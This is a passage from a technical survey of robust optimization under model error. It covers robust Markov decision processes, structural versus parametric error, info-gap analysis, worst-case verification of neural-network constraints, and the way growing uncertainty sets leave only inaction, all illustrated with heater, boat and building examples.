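| Regret-based region, corners only | 7.8 | 39.0 | 61.8 |
| Box | 8.8 | 40.7 | 64.4 |
| Ball | 20.0 | 57.1 | 77.0 |

The regret-based region reduced the mean of the worst 5 percent by 13 percent but raised the overall mean by 46 percent. When the software could choose only corners, it changed a tenth of the decisions and did slightly worse than the prediction alone on all three measures. The box and the ball were at a disadvantage because those methods minimize worst-case cost instead of regret, but Zhao and colleagues report that the regret-based region still performed better when all the methods used the same objective.

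In these problems the item values were uncertain, but the budget constraint was known exactly, so every plan was feasible. A guarantee on regret limits how much worse a decision is than the best alternative, but it would not stop the heaters from exceeding 100 kW. Preventing that requires a region built around errors in their power draw.

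## Wrong parameters and wrong structure in models of the world, 2005 to 2026

The heater operator makes a single decision, but many systems act repeatedly, and each action affects the situation in which they choose the next one. A standard world model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which lists the system's possible states and the available actions. For each state and action, it gives a reward and the probability of moving to each next state (the transition probabilities). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

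Transition probabilities usually come from data, and small errors in them can change which policy is best. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) therefore replace each list of probabilities with a set of possible lists. The best policy is then the one with the highest expected reward under the worst lists in those sets.

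### A separate worst case at every step

The ordinary way to solve a Markov decision process is to work backward from the last step. The robust version does the same but uses the worst probabilities in each set. Let P(s, a) be the set of transition probabilities for action a in state s, and let V_t(s) be the best guaranteed reward from step t onward. Then

V_t(s) = max over a of { min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + V_{t+1}(s′)] },

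where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and r is the reward. Researchers often describe the minimum as the choice of an imaginary opponent, "nature".

Suppose a supply boat can sail to an island and back. A completed round trip is worth 100, staying in harbor is worth 50, and a failure on either leg is worth nothing. Nobody knows which way the current runs. If it runs east all day, the outward leg succeeds with probability 0.9 and the return leg with probability 0.6. If it runs west all day, the two probabilities are swapped.

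The recursion starts at the island. The worst probability for the return leg is 0.6, so being at the island is worth 60. The worst probability for the outward leg is also 0.6, so sailing is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36. Staying is worth 50, so the boat stays in harbor.

But sailing is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54 whichever way the current runs, so it is the better choice in both models. The recursion undervalued it by combining a westward current on the way out with an eastward current on the way back.

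A set of models is rectangular if any transition probabilities it allows for one state can be combined with any it allows for the others. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes this from a stronger version in which the probabilities for each action within a state can also be combined freely.

Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because the worst case can be found separately for each state. With 50 states and two candidate lists of probabilities for each, there are about 10¹⁵ complete models, but the recursion only has to compare two lists in each state. Without rectangularity, finding the worst case can be NP-hard even for one fixed policy. Grand-Clément proves this using the problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. If the only reward comes from being at the starting point, the worst-case model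 delays each return for as long as possible. The worst case reaches a certain value exactly when a complete tour exists, so computing it would solve the route problem. Grand-Clément also proves that, for convex sets of models, the recursion is correct for all rewards, starting points and discount rates only if the set is rectangular.

The excess caution can grow with every step. If the boat must complete five round trips, its chance of success is 0.54⁵, or 4.6 percent, with either current, but the recursion gives 0.36⁵, or 0.6 percent.

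Iyengar gives an example with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its color. A prize of 90 for red is worth 30 on average, whatever the proportions. Under rectangularity, the worst case can combine different proportions at the two steps. At the first step, all 60 other balls are green, so the chance that the draw isn't green is one third. At the second step, all 60 are blue, so the chance of red, given that the draw isn't green, is also one third. The worst-case value of the prize is then 10.

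Sets fitted to data have a similar problem. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui start with a region that limits the misfit between the model and the data, summed over all states. The recursion then lets the misfit in every state reach the full limit at once. With 50 states, the combined misfit can be 50 times as large as the original region permits.

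Nilim and El Ghaoui also compare the worst case when the probabilities are fixed once with the worst case when they can change at every step. They prove that the two are the same for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. This doesn't help the boat, because its two legs begin in different states, so the worst-case probabilities can differ between the legs without changing over time.

Iyengar tested the method on randomly generated problems in which the decision maker chooses when to stop and collect a reward. At 95 percent confidence, the robust policies gave up about 15 percent of the nominal value, but their worst-case value was more than two and a half times that of the nominal policy. The worst-case comparison probably overstates the practical benefit, because it assumes that the worst case is set separately for each state. The robust calculation took less than twice as long as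 the ordinary one with 500 states and almost five times as long with 2,000.

### Parametric and structural error

All these sets are designed for parametric error, where the model has the right form but the wrong numbers. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, for instance, uses an observed history to build a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability. As the history grows, the region can shrink around the true values. A structural error is a mistake in the model's form, such as a missing variable, mechanism or dependence, so the parameters may have no true values for the region to shrink around.

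Suppose a model records whether a pump is working but not how old it is. New pumps fail in 1 percent of months and old ones in 19 percent, and the records contain equal numbers of each. With two failures in 20 pump-months, a 95 percent interval for the failure rate runs from about 1 to 32 percent, which includes the rate for old pumps by luck. With 200 failures in 2,000 pump-months, the interval runs from about 9 to 11 percent and excludes the true rates for both new and old pumps. For a plant whose pumps are all old, more data have made the interval worse.

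Rectangularity helps here because Iyengar's formulation allows different probabilities after every history. The worst case therefore also covers a world in which failures depend on age, provided the set contains every rate that occurs. Of the two intervals, only the wide one does.

The heater plans can exceed the power limit when the model omits a dependence between errors. The ellipsoidal and budgeted plans both have a total output of 91.1 and a guaranteed risk of at most 5 percent. Suppose a voltage fault raises every coefficient from 1 to 1.1. Each coefficient is still well within its range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the heaters draw 1.1 × 91.1 = 100.2 kW, which is over the limit. The guarantee fails because the probability bound holds only for independent errors.

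Records of individual heaters may not reveal the mistake. If the fault occurs on one day in ten, each heater's record shows a coefficient of 1.1 on a tenth of days and 1 on the others. When the records for different heaters come from different days, they fit a shared fault and independent faults equally well. The plan breaks the limit on one day in ten if the fault is shared, but only about once in 10²⁵ days if the faults are independent, because all twenty-five would have to coincide.

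Measuring all the heaters on the same days would reveal the dependence only if the fault occurred during the measurements. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 days on average has a 74 percent chance of not appearing in 300 days of records.

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, attribute the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007 partly to the same error, the assumption that defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated. Lenders then optimized against a model that included this assumption. The heater operator does the same on a smaller scale, since assuming independence raised the output from 83.3 to 91.1.

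### Larger sets, discrepancy terms and rival models

The operator can cover the voltage fault by enlarging the ellipsoid, but has to know the size of the fault to choose the radius. Raising the radius from 2.448 to 2.5 is enough for this fault and lowers the output only from 91.1 to 90.9. A 15 percent fault needs a radius of 3.75, which lowers the output to 87.0, and a 20 percent fault needs a radius of 5, which gives the same output as the box.

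Enlarging a ball of distributions can reduce the output much more. In the earlier Wasserstein example, every recorded heater coefficient is exactly 1. A ball that includes a permanent 10 percent rise in all of them needs a radius of 0.1, and a ball that large also includes a distribution in which every coefficient triples on 5 percent of days. Under a 5 percent chance constraint, the output falls to 33.3, although 90.9 would be safe with the permanent rise. Capping the coefficients at 1.2 raises the output to 83.3.

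A discrepancy term is more selective. It is an extra quantity in the model that represents the difference between the model's prediction and reality. For the heaters, the operator could write

aᵢ = 1 + s + eᵢ,

where s is a shared error between 0 and 0.1 and the eᵢ are independent errors of at most 0.1. The discrepancy in the total draw is then 25sx. Protecting against the largest s and applying the 5 percent bound to the independent errors gives an output of 87.0. The guarantee now holds during the fault, and the operator still benefits from the cancellation of the other errors.

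The form and limits of the term are hard to choose. If the operator estimates s from records that contain no fault, the estimate is zero and the output rises to 95.3. The same fault then produces a draw of 104.9 kW, a bigger overrun than before.

Another option is to list several complete models and require the policy to work under each. For the boat, one model would have an eastward current and the other a westward current, and sailing would correctly be worth 54. Keeping each model whole avoids the impossible combinations that rectangularity allows, but gives up the simple recursion. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes intermediate sets, which can relate transition probabilities across some states and still allow backward recursion.

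When models disagree, a decision maker can also benefit from learning which one is correct. In an example from Grand-Clément, a decision maker repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, and the system then returns to the start. Two models disagree about which action leads to the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, choosing at random every time is worth 2.37, while choosing at random once and then using whichever action the result shows to be good is worth 4.29.

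The second policy depends on one of the two models being right. Suppose the actions swap their effects after the first choice, which neither model allows. The policy then chooses the bad action forever and earns 0.45 on average, while choosing at random still earns 2.37. A policy that exploits the differences between models can therefore do worse than a cautious one if none of the models is right.

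### Info-gap analysis

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory is for cases in which nobody can say how large the set should be. The analyst starts with an estimate û and an acceptable level of performance r. The robustness of a decision x is the largest α for which

f(x, u) ≥ r for every u within α of û,

where f measures performance. The analyst then compares decisions by their robustness, or plots how robustness falls as r rises. Inverse robustness, the earlier method of fixing the loss and maximizing the set, has a similar structure.

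For heaters that must deliver a total output of 90, α is the 11.1 percent margin calculated earlier. This is enough for the voltage fault, which makes them draw 99 kW. Info-gap analysis gives this margin because it does not assume independence.

Moshe Sniedovich's main criticism is that the method is meant for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be very wrong, yet it explores only the area around that estimate. Suppose u could be anywhere from 0 to 10 and the estimate is 1. Plan A works only when u is between 0.7 and 1.3. Plan B works everywhere except between 1.1 and 1.2. Plan A has a robustness of 0.3 and plan B has 0.1, so the method ranks A higher, even though A fails in 94 percent of the range and B fails in 1 percent.

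Defenders answer that the estimate is the best information available, so it is useful to know how wrong it can be before a plan fails. Ben-Haim argues that a worst case over an unlimited range would be infinitely bad and wouldn't help anyone choose. These are good reasons to calculate the margin, but they don't show that the true value is likely to lie within it. Sniedovich showed that the calculation is a form of Wald's maximin rule, so it depends on the chosen set just as other worst-case methods do.

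### Correcting a model that refitting cannot repair

*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, October 2026) studies prediction errors that remain however much data a model receives. Suppose a building draws 50 kW on 90 percent of days and 60 kW on the rest, but the model can only predict the same load every day. The closest such prediction is 50 kW, which is at a Wasserstein distance of 1 kW from the true distribution. Refitting the model on more data cannot reduce that distance, so a Wasserstein ball around the fitted model needs a radius of at least 1 kW to contain the true distribution.

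Their method, diagnostic transport, keeps the model and learns a correction from separate calibration data. For each recorded outcome, it computes the percentile the model assigned to it. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly. Suppose the model predicts that 10 percent of power outages last longer than 12 hours, but 25 percent of recorded outages do. The correction then moves the outcome at the model's 75th percentile up to 12 hours. The method applies the same correction to every distribution in the ball, which changes the ball's center and shape. Zhou and colleagues prove that the necessary radius shrinks to zero if the estimated correction approaches the true one and the number of simulated outcomes grows.

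They tested the method on four kinds of simulated error, using a model that assumes normally distributed outcomes with constant variance. When the error was a shift in the average, refitting the model became competitive once there was enough data. Refitting could not correct the other three errors, which were a local increase in variance, a skewed distribution with a heavy tail, and a rare group of very high outcomes. Diagnostic transport led to better decisions in all three cases. Changing the ball's shape as well as its center helped most with the rare high outcomes.

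The other test used substation outage records from an electric utility in Indianapolis. Zhou and colleagues fitted a model to data from 2014 to 2016 and then made monthly decisions from January 2017, using only earlier records. An ordinary Wasserstein ball around the original model became more conservative over time. Refitting the model reduced this conservatism, but diagnostic transport had lower and steadier regret for most of the period, including for severe outages. A version that used the corrected forecast without a ball also did well, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the correction.

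The guarantee requires an accuracy bound for the correction. Independent calibration cases can provide that bound, but the outage records are grouped by substation and change over time, so the guarantee doesn't cover the outage test. In both tests, Zhou and colleagues tuned the radius by how well it performed on other data instead of using the radius from their theorem.

The method also handles only one uncertain number at a time. An operator who applied it to each heater separately could correct all twenty-five distributions and still miss the shared fault. Applying it to the total draw at a common output would capture the fault, provided the fault occurred on some of the calibration days.

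### Which structural errors fit inside a ball

A ball of distributions can contain a structural error if the error changes only the probabilities of outcomes that the model can describe. The table uses heater records in which every coefficient is 1, and again measures Wasserstein distance by the largest change in any coefficient.

| What the model left out | Wasserstein radius needed | Relative-entropy radius needed |
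|---|---|---|
| A shared fault adds 10% on one day in ten | 0.01 | 0.105, if 1.1 is a listed value |
| Every coefficient is permanently 10% higher | 0.1 | No radius is enough |
| The supply limit falls from 100 to 80 kW | No radius is enough | No radius is enough |

The first row shows that a ball can include a dependence absent from the data. A set that requires zero correlation between the heaters would exclude that dependence, however large the set was otherwise. The relative-entropy ball fails in the second row, as it did for the building's misreading meter.

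In the third row, the distributions in the ball cover only the twenty-five coefficients, and the model fixes the limit at 100 kW. Even the cautious box plan draws 83.3 kW when all the coefficients are 1, so it would exceed the new limit. The operator could add the limit as a twenty-sixth uncertain number, but would first have to realize that it can change. A robust Markov decision process has the same restriction, because its transition probabilities can only cover states the model already lists.

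Heaters that wear out under harder use are an intermediate case. A ball of distributions centered on records from gentle use protects the plan only if it contains the distribution that the plan produces.

Lehman and colleagues connect such omissions to the economist Frank Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. They argue that Markov decision processes usually assume that a system operates in the same world it trained in. Optimizing hard under that assumption can make the system more fragile when something new happens. Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction and held that one can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. But a probability for "something else" isn't enough to check a constraint, because one must also know how much power the heaters would draw if it happened.

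As an alternative, Lehman and colleagues suggest methods modeled on evolution, which keep producing varied strategies and discard those that fail in new conditions. These methods work without anyone listing the possible surprises in advance, but they depend on failures, which a large population of strategies can survive but a single system with a hard safety limit may not.

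## Robust constraints when the model is a neural network or a simulator, 2017 to 2026

The heater model is a single linear inequality, and a Markov decision process is a table of probabilities, but many newer models are neural networks or simulators. With these, it can be hard to check even one fixed plan against every value in an uncertainty set.

A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units called neurons. In a common type of network, each neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights, adds a constant to get z, and outputs max(z, 0), a function called ReLU.

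Suppose a building's equipment draws x kW under a 100 kW limit, and the temperature forecast has an error u between −1 and 1. If the day is colder than forecast, u is positive and the heating draws up to 10 kW extra. If it is warmer, u is negative and the cooling draws up to 6 kW extra. A network with two neurons gives the total draw:

x + 10 max(u, 0) + 6 max(−u, 0).

The worst case is u = 1, so the largest safe x is 90.

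### Why duality no longer gives the answer

Linear robust counterparts come from the dual of the worst-case search. The dual has the same optimal value as the search when the constraint function is linear in the uncertain numbers or, under mild conditions, concave. A concave function has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, but the building's draw has two peaks, 6 kW above x at u = −1 and 10 kW above x at u = 1. For a function like this, a dual still gives an upper bound on the worst case, but the bound can be too high. The methods for linear problems in *Robust Optimization* therefore don't carry over directly, and *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021) lists networks being neither convex nor concave as a major obstacle.

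The same difficulty arises when the constraint is linear but a network defines the uncertainty set. Goerigk and Kurtz (2020), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, train a network so that typical past data produce outputs close to a fixed center. The uncertainty set contains every u whose output lies within distance R of that center. This set can be nonconvex, and even in separate pieces, so the usual duality results don't apply.

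Underestimating the worst case is much more serious than overestimating it. A search that starts at u = −0.2 and only climbs will stop at u = −1 and return a worst case of 6 kW. The operator then sets x = 94, and the building draws 104 kW on a cold day. If a method overestimates the worst case at 16 kW, the operator sets x = 84, which is safe but wastes 6 kW. A guarantee therefore needs the exact worst case or an upper bound on it. Searching and sampling give only lower bounds, which can prove that a plan is unsafe but not that it is safe.

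### Encoding a network exactly

Mixed-integer programming can find the exact worst case of a ReLU network. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z lies between L and H, where L is negative and H is positive. The encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and requires the neuron's output y to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Ha and y ≤ z − L(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. Either way, y = max(z, 0). *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gives this check.

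The building needs two such variables, one for heating and one for cooling. If only the heating variable is 1, u can't be negative and the extra draw is at most 10 kW. If only the cooling variable is 1, the extra draw is at most 6 kW. If the two variables are equal, u must be 0 and there is no extra draw. The exact worst case is therefore 10 kW.

With k neurons there are 2ᵏ combinations of zeros and ones. Solvers can usually rule out large groups of combinations at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems that show why. Each one encodes a 3-SAT puzzle, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. A puzzle with v variables and c conditions becomes a network with one hidden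 layer of c + 2v neurons. Each input ranges from 0 to 1, and the second output is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. When the second output isn't positive, the first can reach 1 only if the inputs solve the puzzle. A method that quickly found the worst case for every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Goerigk and Kurtz prove a similar hardness result for their network-defined sets, even when the constraint is linear.

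Good bounds on z make the problem smaller. If L is at least 0, the neuron always outputs z, and if H is at most 0, it always outputs 0. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that these stable neurons need no 0-or-1 variable, so the number of combinations depends on how many neurons remain unstable.

### Upper bounds from relaxations

A relaxation replaces the network with a simpler description that allows every true output and possibly some impossible ones, so the worst case over the relaxation is at least as bad as the real one. *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) describes the simplest way to get bounds, passing a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time. For the building, this gives a heating draw of 0 to 10 kW and a cooling draw of 0 to 6 kW, so the upper bound on the extra draw is 16 kW.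 The calculation doesn't account for both draws depending on the same u, so it allows heating and cooling to run at full power together.

This kind of error can grow with every layer. Suppose a layer receives a number v between −1 and 1, its two neurons compute h₁ = max(v, 0) and h₂ = max(−v, 0), and it passes on 2(h₁ + h₂) − 1. Since h₁ + h₂ is just the absolute value of v, the true output is also between −1 and 1, however many such layers follow one another. Interval bounds give a different result:

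| Layers | True range | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 3 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 7 |
| 3 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 15 |
| 10 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 2,047 |

After the first layer, the bounds let h₁ and h₂ both equal 1, although one of them is always 0. Each further layer roughly doubles the upper bound. A plan that had to be safe for an output of 2,047 would probably be useless, even though the true output never exceeds 1.

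A tighter relaxation comes from the mixed-integer encoding. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the third and fourth constraints together imply

y ≤ H(z − L)/(H − L).

For the building, the heating draw is then at most 5(1 + u) and the cooling draw at most 3(1 − u). Their sum is at most 8 + 2u, which never exceeds 10. The linear relaxation gives the exact answer here because it bounds both draws in terms of u. It also keeps the range at −1 to 1 through every layer of the second example, provided the software computes each layer's bounds with the same relaxation. If the software instead used the interval bounds of −1 and 3 for the second layer, the relaxation would allow h₁ to be 1.5 when v is 1.

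With several inputs, the linear relaxation can be loose even when L and H are as tight as possible. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, where both inputs range from 0 to 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, z is −0.5 and the neuron outputs 0, but the relaxation allows 0.25. Extra constraints can remove this error, but they make the problem larger. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) states that the basic encoding's relaxations can be quite poor and depend strongly on the bounds for z.

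Splitting the uncertainty set also tightens a relaxation. Computing interval bounds separately for cold days and warm days gives the building operator 10 kW and 6 kW, so the overall bound is exact. Branch and bound repeats this, splitting the cases it can't yet settle, but the number of cases to check can grow exponentially.

### A planner and an adversary

Encoding or relaxing the network checks whether one fixed plan is safe. To find the best safe plan, software can use the loop recommended by Gorissen and colleagues, in which a planner optimizes against a short list of cases and an adversary searches for a case that breaks the plan. The planner's problem has fewer constraints than the full robust problem, so its optimal value is at least as good. If the adversary proves that the plan satisfies the constraint for every u in U, no other robust plan has a better objective value.

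The safety guarantee depends on that proof. Suppose the planner starts with u = 0 and proposes x = 100. An exact adversary returns u = 1, the planner lowers x to 90, and the adversary confirms that no value of u breaks the limit. An adversary that always starts hill climbing at u = −0.2 returns u = −1 instead. The planner lowers x to 94, the adversary finds no further violation, and the loop stops with an unsafe plan.

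An adversary that uses a relaxation never accepts an unsafe plan, but it can reject a safe one. Interval bounds at x = 90 allow a draw of 106 kW, although no real u produces it. The adversary then has no case to add to the list, so the loop can't continue unless the software splits the set or uses a tighter bound.

Goerigk and Kurtz give an exact adversary for their network-defined sets but use a faster one in their experiments. Their network has 100 ReLU neurons, with about 10³⁰ possible on/off combinations. The faster adversary checks only the combinations that occur for recorded data, so it solves at most one convex problem per record. It can miss a worse case elsewhere in the set, so the plans have no guarantee over the whole set. They still often did better on new data than plans from two simpler kinds of set. With 40 uncertain numbers and 500 records, solving took 281 seconds on average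 in one test, compared with 2 seconds for one of the simpler methods.

When the model is linear, the adversary can find the worst case exactly and with little computation. *Robust Optimal Network Reduction for Distribution Systems* (Mokhtari, Bagrow and colleagues, 2026) replaces a local electricity grid with a smaller equivalent that must reproduce its voltages to within 0.1 percent of their nominal level. For a fixed reduction, the error is linear in the uncertain loads, so a formula gives the worst case. Each new case rules out the current reduction, and there are finitely many reductions, so alternating between choosing a reduction and finding its worst case must end with an optimal one.

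They tested the method on a real grid in Vermont with 8,387 nodes. Enforcing the error limit in only two recorded cases removed 69.3 percent of the nodes, but errors in other recorded cases reached 102.7 times the limit. Enforcing it over all weighted averages of the training records removed 49.9 percent. For an ellipsoid, the loop cut memory use by a factor of more than 18 compared with writing out the robust counterpart. For a box, the loop was slower, taking 19 minutes instead of 4. The guarantee applies to a linear approximation of the voltages, so errors in the real grid could still exceed the limit.

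### Sampling a simulator

With a black-box simulator, the operator can choose the inputs and see the outputs but can't encode or relax the computation between them. They can still test a fixed plan on random values of u, much as the unused cases test a scenario solution. A plan with a violation probability above 1 percent has less than a one in a million chance of passing all 1,375 independent runs.

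This assurance is statistical and depends on the distribution of u. The runs can miss a rare fault, as the heater records could. If a plan fails only when ten independent, uniformly distributed inputs are all in the top tenth of their ranges, random runs will find the fault about once in ten billion tries. An adversarial search may find it much sooner, but a failed search doesn't prove that there is no fault.

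The test runs must also be separate from the runs used to choose the plan. The earlier scenario bound accounts for choosing the plan on the same runs when the problem is convex, but a simulator's constraint is generally nonconvex in the decision, so it is simpler to test the final plan on new runs.

Sampling can give a guaranteed upper bound if the operator knows how quickly the output can change. In the building example, the draw changes by at most 10 kW per unit of u. A grid of 21 values from −1 to 1 comes within 0.05 of every u, so the true worst case is at most 0.5 kW above the largest sampled draw, and x = 89.5 is certainly safe. But the 10 kW figure has to come from the physics of the building, since simulator runs can't prove it. A grid this fine over ten uncertain numbers would also need about 17 trillion runs.

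Another option is to train a network to imitate the simulator and analyze the network instead. A proof about the network applies to the simulator only if it allows for the largest difference between their outputs. If they never differ by more than 2 kW, keeping the network's prediction below 98 kW keeps the simulator's output below 100 kW. Good results on test data don't establish such a limit, because test accuracy gives no provable guarantee of how a network behaves, as *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) points out.

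### Optimizing with large networks

Software can now optimize decisions with very large neural networks in their constraints if it doesn't have to find the exact worst case. In *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025) plan the output of generators in a simulated power grid with 37 connection points. A neural network predicts the lowest frequency at each point after the loss of one generator, and the plan must keep that frequency at or above 59.4 Hz. They compare exposing every neuron to the solver with supplying only the network's outputs and derivatives.

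| Parameters in the network | Interior exposed | Interior hidden, CPU | Interior hidden, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 4 s | 7 s | 5 s |
| 578,000 | 399 s | 5 s | 3 s |
| 4 million | 8,858 s | 3 s | 1 s |
| 68 million | Over 5 hours | 37 s | 2 s |
| 592 million | No result | 144 s | 3 s |

Hiding the interior also removes the information a solver needs to build relaxations, so this method finds only local optima. That is acceptable for choosing a cheap plan, since a local optimum that satisfies the constraint is still feasible for the network, but not for an adversarial search, which needs the worst case. In their other test, the software looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misread a handwritten digit. With a network of 5 million parameters, one version found a change of size 6.1 and the other found one of 5.9, so the first had overestimated the distance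 to the nearest failure.

Parker and colleagues trained the grid network on only 110 simulations because they wanted to test the optimization method, not the network's accuracy. Their three-second solution is therefore weak evidence about whether a real grid would stay above 59.4 Hz.

Bouchet and Vidal (2025), in *Optimization by Directional Attacks*, also avoid looking inside the network. An attack is a small change to a network's input that pushes its output in a chosen direction. In one example, changing each color value in a photograph by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, made a network identify a Samoyed dog as a crane with almost 100 percent confidence. Bouchet and Vidal use attacks to improve a decision, alternating them with a slower search of points around the current one.

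Tests of the combined method covered an image-matching problem with 100 variables, a game-map problem with 64, and a biodiesel problem with 40 reactor tanks, each with its own reaction time and heating power. It gave the best results in the first two. In the third, the slower search alone made more progress in the same running time. Attacks alone were unreliable. The theory behind the combined method guarantees convergence only to a local solution.

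Their experiments replaced the constraints with a penalty on the square of any violation. This penalty is almost zero just beyond the edge of a constraint, so a small violation can improve the objective. In the game-map problem, a chosen route had to become at least 1.5 times cheaper than the original. In their worst runs, the five methods achieved ratios of only 1.36 to 1.48. Neither this study nor the power-grid plan requires the constraints to hold over an uncertainty set, which would add a search for the worst case at every step.

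### What verification software can prove

The neural-network verification competition tests that search directly. Each problem gives a fixed network and a set of inputs, and the software must prove that a property holds for the whole set or find an input that violates it. This is the adversary's task for a single plan. A correct answer scores 10 points, "unknown" scores zero and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75 percent of the time.

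In July 2026, α,β-CROWN won the competition, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It used fast linear relaxations and branch and bound to prove the property in 1,982 problems and find a violation in 1,182. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. The organizers recorded one wrong or unsupported answer for the winner and 94 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, so the reliability of a reported proof depends on the software that produced it. Some entries also gave weaker assurances. SobolBox, for example, could report that a property held after sampling the network's outputs, which its developer describes as unsound.

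The largest network had 138 million parameters, but some of the problems for it changed only a single pixel of an image. Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. Before the competition, one contributor ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six image networks trained to resist small changes. After 1,000 seconds per problem, 5 percent of all the problems remained unsettled, as did 14 percent of those for the hardest network.

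The problems closest to planning with a world model are far smaller. One group of problems combines a controller, a model of how a system moves, and a network that marks some states as safe. The software must prove that every marked state satisfies the safety limits and that the system never leaves the marked region. These problems have only two to six state variables and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Another group uses a small network trained to imitate the motion of a drone, so a proof covers only the network, not the drone.

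Rounding errors matter when a plan has no slack, because most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while a computer running the network rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted violations within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly reported a violation of its relaxed version. Under the 2026 rules, a reported violation could overturn another tool's proof only if it met the original conditions with no tolerance. A planner can avoid most such disputes by leaving a little slack beyond the proven bound.

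### Automated reformulation with language models

Language models can now derive many robust counterparts, but so far mainly for problems where duality applies. In *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) test them on linear programs with box, budgeted and polyhedral uncertainty sets. The standard problems have two to five variables and the larger ones six or seven. Giving DeepSeek-V4-Flash notes drawn from earlier mistakes raised its accuracy from 87.5 to 97.4 percent on the standard problems and from 76.0 to 85.4 percent on the larger ones. Accuracy was 81.3 percent on 32 problems described in ordinary language, some with whole-number decisions.

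Chen and colleagues leave conic problems, such as those with ellipsoidal sets, and problems with adjustable decisions for future work. They count an answer as correct if its optimal value matches the known one to within 0.0001. A user with a new problem has no known value to compare with, but can compute the proposed plan's worst case directly. For the linear problems in this benchmark, that calculation is a small linear program. It would show whether the plan breaks a constraint, but not whether it is more cautious than necessary.

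## When caution leaves only inaction, 2020 to 2026

A plan can satisfy a constraint for every value in the uncertainty set and still be useless. Twenty-five heaters that stay switched off never exceed the 100 kW limit, whatever their coefficients are, but they produce no heat. As the uncertainty set grows, the best robust plan gets closer to leaving them all off.

### Why a larger set leaves fewer decisions

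Suppose an uncertainty set U is part of a larger set V. Any decision that satisfies the constraint for every u in V also satisfies it for every u in U. Enlarging the set can therefore remove feasible decisions but never add any. The same is true of ambiguity sets, which contain distributions instead of values.

In a linear constraint a′x ≤ b with b positive, x = 0 is always feasible, because the left-hand side is zero for every a. If a can lie anywhere in an ellipsoid of radius θ centered at ā, the constraint becomes ā′x + θL(x) ≤ b, where L(x) is the length of the scaled decision. If every coefficient is uncertain, L(x) is positive for every nonzero x, so each nonzero x becomes infeasible once θ exceeds (b − ā′x)/L(x), and only x = 0 is feasible at every radius.

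At any radius, some small decisions also remain feasible. The heaters' total output can be at most 2,500/(25 + θ), which is 91.1 at the earlier radius of 2.448, 50 at a radius of 25, and 10 at a radius of 225.

If doing nothing is also risky, there may be no feasible decision. Suppose the heaters warm a hospital and must produce at least 90 in total. Switching them off breaks this requirement, and once θ exceeds 2.78, every plan that meets it could break the power limit.

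Uncertainty about the limit can have the same effect. *Robust Solutions to Multi-Objective Linear Programs with Uncertain Data* (2014) points out that if both sides of a constraint are uncertain, a large enough uncertainty ball contains a constraint that no solution can satisfy, such as 0 ≤ −1. For the heaters, a negative limit would mean that other equipment already overloads the supply, so switching the heaters off would not be enough.

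An example from *Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs* (2020) amounts to choosing one number x with 2x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 3. In the nominal problem, x can be anything from −3 to 0. In the robust version, the coefficient and right-hand side of each constraint can move by a combined distance of up to r. Any positive r rules out x = 0, which is on the edge of the first constraint, because that constraint's right-hand side can fall below zero. At r = 1, only values from about −1.33 to −0.58 remain feasible. At r = √2, only x = −1 is feasible, and at any larger r no value is.

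### Robots that freeze

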